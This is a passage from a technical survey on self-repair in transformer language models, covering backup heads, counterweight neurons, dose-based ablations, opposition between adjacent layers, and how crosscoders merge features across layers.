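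Rushing and Nanda offered an intuitive reason for the drop in σ. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components probably promote it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream vector, and replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Zero ablation can have an especially strong effect. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, replacing a helpful output with zeros could raise the correct token's logit.

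They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect. This ratio becomes extreme when the direct effect is small, so they cut off all values below 0% and above 100% before averaging. The average would also be 30% if normalisation fully covered the loss on three tokens out of ten and did nothing on the rest. The paper acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough indication, but it sometimes presents the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

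Normalisation matters less when the score is the difference between two logits, because the same factor multiplies both. With a logit difference of 3.56, as in GPT-2 small, rescaling by a factor of 1.02 restores only 0.07. Normalisation therefore probably played a minor part in keeping the indirect-object circuit working.

### Neurons that oppose earlier components

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so Rushing and Nanda could also calculate each neuron's direct effect. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP, and selected the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron typically had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure, meaning that the neuron cancels less of the signal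 than it did before. The MLP as a whole nearly always promoted the correct token, so measuring only entire layers would not have revealed that some neurons worked against it.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases studied, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. Different neurons do the repair on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for head 10.11 on more than 16% of the tokens.

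The concentration partly follows from the method, because picking the largest changes separately for each token will always turn up some large ones. Rushing and Nanda also found that roughly 60% of the neurons in the final MLPs barely changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. The top few neurons can therefore contribute more repair than the whole layer. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was typically an erasure neuron, so anti-erasure can't fully explain the repair there.

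### What later studies found

Work published in 2026 confirms that self-repair occurs widely, although the models it uses are often older. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the indirect-object task with GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They set the outputs of name-moving heads to zero and divided the result exactly into parts:

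H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the removed heads had made to the logit difference. R is the amount by which copy-suppression heads reduce their opposition, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. H is the loss in logit difference that remains at the output.

When the researchers removed the ten strongest heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 of that by suppressing the answer less, other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so. The copy-suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so ending their suppression entirely would have added only another 0.09. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads.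 The researchers call the other components' contribution the backup response, but it doesn't measure backups alone because it also includes any MLP that merely opposes the answer less.

Repair was much weaker in the larger Pythia models. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. Much of the difference came from copy suppression. In the intact state, the smaller model's copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its logit difference, while the larger model's subtracted 0.2, or 5%. Other heads also compensated less in larger models. At a deficit of about 0.8 logits, they offset about 80% of what remained after copy suppression weakened in the smallest model, compared with 9% in the largest.

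The decline in repair with model size is hard to reconcile with the 70% recovery in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model if size alone determines repair. But the two studies used different tasks. The Chinchilla study also removed whole layers and measured a single logit, while the other removed selected heads and measured the difference between the logits of two names. So far, the decline is best read as a result about name retrieval in the models tested.

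Gupta and colleagues also tested damaging heads without removing them. They stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Repair can therefore also occur when a component loses only part of its output.

Backup heads also seem to be common outside GPT-2. Gong and colleagues searched eight other models, from six architecture families, for heads that become more important after a first set is removed. In all eight, adding those heads to an incomplete circuit made it more complete than adding the same number of random heads did.

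Opposition between layers is widespread even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average. Interventions confirmed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution, so removing a layer should also remove some of the opposition to it. But the measurements cover entire vectors, so they don't show how much of the cancelled material is relevant to a particular prediction.

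GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this opposition between neighbouring layers. It therefore cannot have preserved GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect-object task, although individual heads in that model do oppose one another.

### Why a network would repair itself

McGrath and colleagues point out that the Hydra effect looks wasteful. It protects the model against losing a layer, which never happens in ordinary use, and it uses parameters that could do something else.

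Chinchilla repaired itself despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues go further and consider the result to disprove the hypothesis that models develop this redundancy because dropout makes parts of the network unreliable during training. Dropout may still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the indirect-object task increased the self-repair of name mover 9.9, and suggests that dropout and a growing number of backups were responsible. The paper did not test this explanation, and more heads might have learned to move names simply because the training rewarded it.

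Dropout may even work against some forms of repair. Patrawala and colleagues note that Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout after its attention and MLP sublayers, and they tentatively link this to the lack of opposition between adjacent layers. If they are right, dropout could encourage backups but discourage counterweights. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without dropout, and compare both kinds of response.

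McGrath and colleagues proposed "natural dropout" instead. Training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, and a network with spare capacity would suffer less. Redundancy would then be useful during training, even if it has no use afterwards. They present this as conjecture, and the evidence since then is only indirect. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. Training clearly produces the opposition, but it would do so if the opposition lowered the loss for any reason, whether or not components ever break.

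A different explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss at length. It doesn't require any part of the network to have developed as a backup. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, which each layer revises to reduce its error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as moving a name. The earliest one does it and writes a signal to the stream that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead.

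Some experiments support this. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to that head's own input. Some heads, including head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium, then wrote less, and the reduction grew with the amount added. A head would behave this way if it wrote a signal that the task was done and also responded to that signal. Other heads, however, wrote more. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup name movers moving names in ordinary text, so these heads do not act only as backups.

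In another experiment, the backup heads received the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and they began to move names. As the paper notes, this is equivalent to zeroing every layer in between. The experiment is therefore another ablation, and it adds less to the case than the other two observations.

The hypothesis cannot cover everything. Rushing and Nanda saw no repair for previous-token heads or for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, although they call this evidence anecdotal. Some computations also need several steps in a fixed order. The S-inhibition heads, for example, depend on earlier heads to detect the repeated name, and a later layer can't easily redo that whole chain.

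Finally, much of what experimenters measure as repair may be a by-product. Normalisation rescales the stream whatever the experimenter has done to it. Counterweights may exist for reasons unrelated to damage, such as the hedging that Wang and colleagues suggested. Gupta and colleagues propose a more specific reason, based on reading off the prediction after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the advantage of the correct name rose above its final value and then fell again, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that suppression in the smaller models corrects this overshoot, which would also explain why those models have more suppression for damage to release. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but the researchers did not manipulate either one.

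The by-product explanation works well for self-repair that comes from normalisation or from components that stop opposing the ablated one. It is less convincing for the four backup heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the correct name when the name movers are removed, because these heads write something new. Iterative inference is the best-supported explanation for them so far, though the evidence comes from a handful of heads in small models.

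## Second copy or standing opposition

When a later component compensates for a removed one, it may hold a second copy of the variable, or it may already have been opposing the removed component before the removal. The usual measurement of self-repair doesn't distinguish these cases because both can give the same number.

### The same repair from two different causes

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later component E responds to A by subtracting 1, so the output is 2. Removing A also removes E's −1, because E has nothing left to respond to, and the output falls by 2 instead of 3. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 1 of the 3 lost logits, even though E never computed the answer. Removing only E raises the output from 2 to 3, whereas removing a second copy of A's computation would not raise it.

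Now suppose B, a dormant copy, replaces E. B can compute the answer from the text, but it writes nothing while A's signal is present and adds 1 when that signal is gone. Removing A still lowers the logit by 2, and the measured repair is still 1.

| Second component | Intact output | Without A | Without the second component | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, which opposes A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
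| B, a dormant copy | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Removing only the second component raises the output if that component is E and has no effect if it is B. If A has already been removed, removing B lowers the output by one more logit, and removing E has no effect.

A common test for backups compares the joint loss with the sum of the two single losses, but it is less useful here because the joint loss exceeds the sum with either E or B. With E, the single losses are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, and the joint loss is 2. With B, they are 2 and 0, which sum to 2, and the joint loss is 3. The excess that Gong and colleagues found in GPT-2 small therefore does not by itself identify dormant copies.

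A third possibility, C, works like the function u − x in the previous section. It adds 1 based on its own evidence and subtracts 1 in response to A. Removing A completely cannot distinguish C from B, but weakening A gradually can. At half of A's strength, C writes 0.5, whereas B writes nothing until A's signal drops below some threshold. This difference matters less for counting copies, because both B and C, unlike E, push towards the right answer when A carries no information about it.

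### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* weakens a signal in this gradual way. The model's task is to judge whether a short statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner whose wording differs only in one attribute, as in "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Oslo". The researchers score the model by the verdict margin, the average logit of the right verdict's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. They keep only pairs in which the model judges both statements correctly.

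The component they disturb, called the core, consists of one or two MLP neurons that carry much of the verdict. Let a be such a neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 is the same for both statements, and the contrast Δ = a′ − a is what distinguishes them. Any value the researchers might force on the neuron can then be written as

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

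where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its ordinary value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer separates true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite verdict.

For example, take a neuron with activation 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 5, so doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement mean activations of 8, 5 and 2. Solving the formula for λ gives the dose of any other replacement value v:

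λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Zero ablation sets v = 0. On the true statement, Δ is −6, so the dose is about −1.67, well past a full reversal. On the false statement, Δ is +6 and the dose is +1.67, which makes the neuron's signal stronger than normal. Setting this neuron to zero therefore pushes both statements towards "false", even though the experimenter believes they have deleted it.

Mean ablation does better on average, because the mean over a balanced set of statements lies near the midpoint. But the formula divides by the contrast, so pairs with a small contrast can receive large doses, and some doses were as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation with other statements from the same task is roughly equally likely to leave the signal about as it was or to roughly reverse it, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement with the same verdict or the opposite one.

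### Measuring a later unit inside the disturbed model

With the core held at some dose, the researchers measure what a later unit r contributes. They call this a nested intervention, because one intervention takes place inside a model that another has already changed. It works as follows:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner with the core at the mirror-image value on the other side of the midpoint, and record r's activation. In the example above, a dose of ½ means an activation of 6.5 on the true statement and 3.5 on the false one.
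3. Run the first statement again with the core still at dose λ, but give r the activation it had on the partner.

The contribution E_r(λ) is the margin in the first run minus the margin in the third. It is positive if r was supporting the right verdict, because swapping in r's value from the opposite statement then lowers the margin, and negative if r was working against that verdict. The core's dose affects both margins equally, so the direct loss it causes cancels out. E_r also includes r's effects through later layers, which lets the researchers study units in the middle of the model. Methods that read a component's effect directly from the logits become less reliable the further the component is from the output.

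At a dose of zero, the core has the same value on both statements, so any remaining difference between r's two activations must have reached r by another route.

The paper proposes that within the natural range, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, the contribution follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept own_r is what r contributes when the core is neutral. The slope γ_r is how much its contribution changes as the core's signal strengthens. The paper calls a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A relay passes the core's signal on, so weakening the core weakens the relay too, which adds to the damage.

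If E_r simply counted the logits a component writes, E would follow −λ, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of −1. C would follow 1 − λ. B stays at zero until the dose falls far enough and then starts to rise, so it would not follow a line.

### Results in four models

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of four open models: Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The core was a single neuron in Llama and a pair of neurons in each of the others. Reversing the core cut the total verdict margin by 53% to 57%.

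They chose the later units from the models' weights before running any doses. A unit qualified if its output strongly promoted or suppressed words connected with truth or falsity, in any language. Most of the units were MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or directions obtained by decomposing a layer's weight matrix. The core could influence 81 of them. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

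The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at ½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. This accuracy required separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the fit for Mistral predicted the new measurements worse than a flat average would have.

One of the clearest counterweights is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong". Summed over the two statements of a pair, its contribution was −2.1 logits in the intact model and +1.1 with the core reversed, so it went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Anything that opposes the core would make this switch, because a reversed core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so the switch doesn't show that the neuron is a backup. In the first example, forcing A to −3 would make E write +1,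 though E has no information of its own about the answer.

The final normalisation accounted for a good part of the repair in earlier ablation studies but played almost no role here. In an audit of one prominent counterweight each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases it predicted a change in the wrong direction. Rescaling multiplies every logit by a positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support. However, the low figure is partly due to the method, which replaces the core's activation with another value instead of deleting it, so there is no particular reason for the stream vector to shrink. According to the paper, deletion can shrink it, and the audit does not carry over to experiments that delete components.

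Two further results suggest that the slopes describe the network and not just the procedure. The versions of the four models without instruction tuning responded in the same way, so the opposition dates from pretraining. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction in which the core writes also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, though the weights did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative. This alignment correlated about equally well with the units' contributions in the intact model, so it is not a measure of the slope alone.

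### How far the law extends

The counts include only units whose output can be read as "true" or "false". They leave out units that influence the verdict in less obvious ways, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may be quite different among those. The counts also come from a single task, which all four models answered with a single token.

The straight line is also an approximation. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter. The new doses lay between old ones, so predicting the responses to them shows that the response is smooth and nearly straight, which is evidence against a sharp switch in these units, but it doesn't show that a line is the right form. Past full reversal the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on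 their lines beyond that point.

The researchers then tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, for which other people had already chosen the components. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made the pairs by swapping the two names in each sentence. Of the ten heads in later layers of the known circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the stronger of the two copy-suppression heads, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

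Three heads did not fit, including 10.1 and 10.6, which barely responded even though both are on the 2022 list of backup name movers. The new experiment left the third main name mover, 10.0, active, whereas the original removed all three, which may explain some of the difference. The result also depends on how the researchers define the comparison run. Under the definition they used for the four larger models, all ten heads have reliable slopes, but the lines predict responses to new doses less well.

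The third exception was head 11.10, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. The researchers suspected that it was reading the core mostly through head 10.7, whose own response was curved. When they included 10.7 in the core and controlled its dose too, the response of 11.10 became almost straight. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the law holds for this head only once the experimenter knows what else to hold fixed.

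### One mechanism or several

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the responses are already active before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda had found that normalisation and small, changing sets of neurons both contributed, and they thought one clear mechanism unlikely because the amount of repair varied so much between tokens.

Varying doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Resampling gives a different dose each time. In the true/false task, the doses had a variance of 1.35 to 2.48, depending on the core neuron, which is a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 on a scale whose natural range is only 2 wide. With doses this varied, even a perfectly regular counterweight would seem to repair a lot in one run and nothing in the next. But nobody has yet measured doses for the attention heads they studied on ordinary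 text, where sentences have no obvious partners to define the dose by.

Even if this reading is correct, more than one mechanism could be involved. Normalisation still contributes when an experimenter deletes a component. The paper also states that its results do not rule out a component that is nearly silent in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. And a straight line describes a unit's response but not the mechanism that produces it. A neuron that cancels part of an earlier signal and an attention head that copies a name less strongly when the name is already present could both have negative slopes, even though they do quite different things. There is good evidence that many apparent repairs are a release of standing opposition, but results from four models on one task and ten heads in a fifth model fall well short of showing that all of them are.

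### Opposition between neighbouring layers

The counterweights above are single units, picked out for one task. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between whole layers. In five of seven model families, the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream have a cosine similarity of about −0.2. They call this opposition the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.

A cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, and a cosine of −0.1 is already about six standard deviations below zero. Because layers don't write random vectors, the researchers also paired outputs drawn independently from what each layer produces. A typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the average for these pairs. The values for individual tokens and layers form two separate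 groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1, so the overall average doesn't come from a few extreme cases.

The opposition is concentrated in the first two thirds of a model's layers and varies by token. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had on average 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine similarity below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the preceding text, also tended to have high counts. The count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. MLPs seem to make most of the corrections. Their outputs oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output just before them, while attention outputs tend to reinforce each other.

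Two OLMo 2 models developed the opposition during pretraining, just as OLMo 7B did.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by varying how much of the previous layer's vector, a, it received. They added αa to the layer's input, with α between −1 and 1. At α = 1, the layer received twice the usual amount of a and opposed it more strongly. As α fell, the opposition weakened almost linearly, much like the counterweights' response to dose.

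At α = −1, a is entirely missing from the layer's input. A layer that only opposed its predecessor should then have nothing to oppose, and the cosine should be about zero. In many cases it became positive, most strongly in early layers, which means the layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing vector. This is closer to what C does than to what E does. The researchers warn that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the positive response may come from some other form of self-repair. Still, the result suggests that opposition and replacement can occur in the same layer.

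A second experiment looked at which parts of the previous layer's output the next layer corrects. A small change Δ in a layer's input changes its output by about JΔ, where J is the layer's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives). If the response along some direction is μ times the change, then (1 + μ)Δ remains in the stream. When μ is −1, the layer cancels the change completely; when μ is 0, it leaves the change alone; and when μ is 0.5, it strengthens the change by half. The researchers found such directions from the eigenvectors of (J + Jᵀ)/2, the part of J that determines whether a response points with the change or against it.

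They examined the fifty directions along which the previous layer's vector had its largest components. The values of μ clustered around −1 and 0.5 in 50 cases with opposition, and around 0 in 50 cases without it. So a correcting layer cancels some parts of what its predecessor wrote almost completely and strengthens others, rather than just turning everything down. But the fifty directions cover only a little over 15% of the vector's variance, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

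To explain this, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers "propose and reject". One layer writes several candidate features, and the next, after its attention heads have gathered more context, removes those that don't fit. In their example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would cancel the wrong ones. They did not test this, and no experiment has shown that the cancelled directions correspond to meaningful candidates.

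They also considered the more mundane possibility that each layer trims excess output from the one before. Normalisation removes the length of the stream vector from each layer's input, so a layer may write too much in order to ensure an effect. But trimming this excess would produce an even reduction, and the one they found was selective. The opposition also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise the layers' outputs and so should have less excess to trim.

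Correction between neighbouring layers is probably a different effect from the counterweights in the dose experiments. In each of the four models, the steepest counterweight comes three to eleven layers after the nearest core neuron, while the average opposition between whole layers occurs only between direct neighbours. GPT-2 is further evidence that the two effects differ. It has no general opposition between adjacent layers, but its head 10.7 is an especially strong counterweight, and researchers first found backup heads in this model.

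### Which components count as copies

A relay or counterweight may also be a copy, because the slope only predicts whether weakening the core will raise or lower a unit's contribution. The intercept is more informative about copies, because it is the unit's contribution when the core no longer separates true from false. The fitted values in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* include all of the following combinations, in logits per statement.

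| Unit | Type | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution with the core neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 21, neuron 4049 | Counterweight | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | Counterweight | −2.95 | −1.79 |
| Mistral, one direction of an attention head in layer 22 | Counterweight | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 15192 | Relay | +0.20 | +0.15 |

The Llama neuron behaves like E, though its effect is tiny, and its opposition disappears entirely when the core is neutral. Neuron 13033 in Qwen isn't a copy either, but most of its opposition comes from something other than the core, since it still subtracts 1.79 logits when the core is neutral. This is quite typical. Among the 47 units for which the researchers could calculate the core's share of the intact contribution, the median was 39%.

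The Mistral unit is a counterweight by its slope, but it supports the right verdict in the intact model, and slightly more so when the core is neutral. It acts as a second source of the answer, though the core's signal partly reduces its contribution. The line fits this unit only loosely, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Neuron 15192 in Qwen is a relay, but it keeps about three quarters of its contribution without the core's signal. By the standard of redundancy used so far, both units arguably count as at least partial copies, although their slopes have opposite signs.

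Head 10.0 in GPT-2 small shows the same mixture. It is one of the three main name movers and copies the correct name in the intact model, but its slope is slightly negative, so it adds a little more when 9.6 and 9.9 lose their signal. It meets the paper's definition of a counterweight, but it is also another component that does the same job as 9.6 and 9.9.

A positive intercept doesn't prove that the later unit computes the verdict independently. Reversing the core removed only about half of the verdict margin, so other components must also carry verdict information, and the later unit may just be relaying their output. To show that the unit is a second copy, an experimenter would have to neutralise those components as well and check that the unit still contributes.

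If one layer writes a feature and the next cancels it, dictionaries trained on the layers' outputs may contain a latent for each write, and the two latents will often be active on the same text. The pair is not evidence of redundancy, because the model computed the variable only once and then removed it. Deleting the first layer would still look like partial self-repair, as removing A did when E opposed it.

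## How dictionaries trained across layers merge copies

A dictionary trained on several layers at once can use a single latent for a variable that appears at more than one of them, whereas separate per-layer dictionaries would use a new latent at each layer. Whether it merges two appearances of a variable depends on how its equations define a feature and which activations it was trained on.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

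In a crosscoder, all the layers share one list of latent activations. Let h^l be the model's activation vector at layer l. Each layer has its own encoder matrix E^l, and the crosscoder adds up the encoded vectors before setting negative values to zero:

z = ReLU(Σ_l E^l h^l + b)

It then rebuilds every layer's vector from the same z, with a separate decoder for each layer:

ĥ^l = D^l z + b^l

Lindsey and colleagues train it to minimise

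Σ_l ‖h^l − ĥ^l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i (Σ_l ‖D_i^l‖)

where D_i^l is latent i's decoder vector at layer l, the direction that the latent contributes there. The loss has the same two terms as an SAE's, summed over layers, except that the penalty also multiplies each activation by the total length of the latent's decoder vectors. Without those lengths, training could avoid the charge by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

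In this basic version, called acausal, a latent can read layer 12 and help rebuild layer 3, although nothing in layer 12 can affect layer 3. Researchers who want to trace a computation therefore restrict what each latent reads and rebuilds. In a weakly causal crosscoder, a latent reads one layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones. In a strictly causal crosscoder, a latent rebuilds only what the model computes after the point it reads from.

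The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, is strictly causal. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the latents that read the residual stream at layer k have activations

z^k = JumpReLU(E^k h^k)

where JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l adds up the contributions of all latents that read at layer l or earlier:

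m̂^l = Σ_(k ≤ l) D^(k→l) z^k

| Dictionary | What one latent reads | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAE | One layer | The same layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP | That MLP's output |
| CLT | The input of one MLP | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones |

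A CLT does not model what attention heads compute. When Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with CLT latents, they leave the attention layers unchanged.

### What counts as the same feature

A crosscoder latent has one activation per input and a separate decoder vector for each layer. These vectors can therefore point in unrelated directions at layers 5 and 6, but the ratio of the latent's strengths at the two layers is the same on every input.

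Suppose that layers 5 and 6 both write "this text is in French" with strength 3 on most French sentences. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 at both layers fits these writes exactly with an activation of 3. On other French sentences, layer 5 fails to detect the language and only layer 6 writes, again with strength 3. The latent's best activation is then 1.5, which is off by 1.5 at each layer and gives a total squared error of 4.5. If such sentences are common, training will probably add a second latent. A crosscoder therefore merges two writes when their strengths rise and fall together, regardless of their directions.

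In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary to all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each dictionary entry has the same direction at every layer, but its strength can vary. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* applies the same idea to newer models, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the earlier fitting procedure.

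The same dictionary direction can represent different variables at different layers. One of Yun and colleagues' dictionary entries responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest activations include several senses of the word, such as the left hand. By layer 4, they are almost all cases of "left" as a form of "leave", and a simple classifier that uses only this activation can pick out the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%. A crosscoder would need at least two latents to represent the broader variable at layer 0 and the narrower one at layer 4, because they are active on different inputs.

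Yun and colleagues also averaged the 1,000 largest activations of each entry at each layer. The averages changed smoothly with depth, so the researchers concluded that a strong early feature stays to the end with gradually less weight. But they chose the 1,000 examples separately at each layer, so the smooth curves don't show that an entry remains active on the same word as that word passes through the model.

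*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over the layers. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, far more were active at only one. A latent's spread on a single token was about 1% to 10% of its spread over all tokens.

That figure is still compatible with some persistence. In a 24-layer model, a latent that is active at three neighbouring layers on every token, but a different three on different tokens, would score below 2%. The result is still surprising if the residual stream mostly carries features forward unchanged, and the researchers had expected latents to stay active once they switched on. They tried to correct for drifting directions with the tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's coordinates to those of the last layer. Latents then spread over somewhat more layers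 on a single prompt, but the overall results changed little. The paper concludes that drift is a serious obstacle to finding a model's variables with SAEs.

The same researchers had first tried joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector, as a crosscoder in effect does. They abandoned this because a single set of activations cannot show at which layers a latent is active on a given token. A crosscoder's decoder norms show at which layers a latent is strong, but they are fixed after training. If a variable fades after layer 8 in one sentence and after layer 15 in another, one crosscoder latent cannot represent the difference.

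Researchers can also train one SAE per layer and match the latents afterwards. One way is to correlate their activations over a large amount of text, which is close to the crosscoder's standard. Another is to compare decoder vectors, which needs no text and is close to Yun's. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* uses decoder vectors. For a latent with unit decoder vector u in one SAE, it picks the latent

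j = argmax_k (u · w_k)

in the other, where w_k is the unit decoder vector of latent k. The rule always returns some latent, however poor the best match is, and it can give several latents the same partner.

One-to-one assignment prevents two latents from sharing a partner, though this may matter little in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched latents with and without this constraint in SAEs trained with different random seeds, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of active latents matters more. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches latents between layers from their weights, found it harder to match them accurately when more than 100 were active at once. It also found that reconstructing a layer from an earlier layer's latents harmed the model's predictions more than using the layer's own SAE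 did.

A failed match is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that an SAE's latents vary with the random seed, so a latent at layer 5 may lack a match at layer 6 only because the two training runs turned out differently. Even well-matched latents may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether ablations carry over between matched latents in DINOv2, a vision model. At layer 6, they did not carry over for 208 of 512 strong matches. Both studies compared SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer. Matching across layers has the same problem, along with drift between layers.

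Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that this randomness may make it difficult to group SAE latents after training. A crosscoder does the grouping during training. Its latents may still vary with the seed, but the layers it covers share one set of latents.

### What the penalty rewards

A crosscoder can merge two writes into one latent, or it can use two latents, one with a decoder vector only at layer 5 and the other with a decoder vector only at layer 6. Suppose the variable has an activation of 1 and its decoder vector has length 1 at each layer. The penalty above is then 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for the merged latent and 1 + 1 = 2 for the two separate latents, so it favors neither.

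The alternative is to concatenate a latent's decoder vectors and penalize the Euclidean length of the result. The merged latent's penalty is then √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while the separate latents' penalties still total 2.

| Measure | Merged, 2 layers | Split, 2 layers | Merged, n layers | Split, n layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of decoder norms | 2 | 2 | n | n |
| Norm of the concatenated decoder | 1.41 | 2 | √n | n |
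| Number of active latents | 1 | 2 | 1 | n |

For a variable present at 16 layers, the concatenated-norm penalty is 4 with one merged latent and 16 with separate ones. Lindsey and colleagues note that this penalty gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents in the whole model. They used the sum of norms anyway, partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary per-layer SAEs.

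A crosscoder trained with the sum of norms may still merge copies, because its dictionary has a limited size. If it uses two latents for one variable, it has one fewer for something else, and the reconstruction error rises. This pressure to merge is indirect, and a large dictionary probably weakens it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found such unmerged copies in practice. Their crosscoder covered one layer in each of two models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, instead of two layers in one model, but the penalty works the same way. The crosscoder had split some shared concepts into two latents, one that seemed to belong only to the chat model and one that seemed to belong only to the base model, with a cosine similarity of 1 between them.

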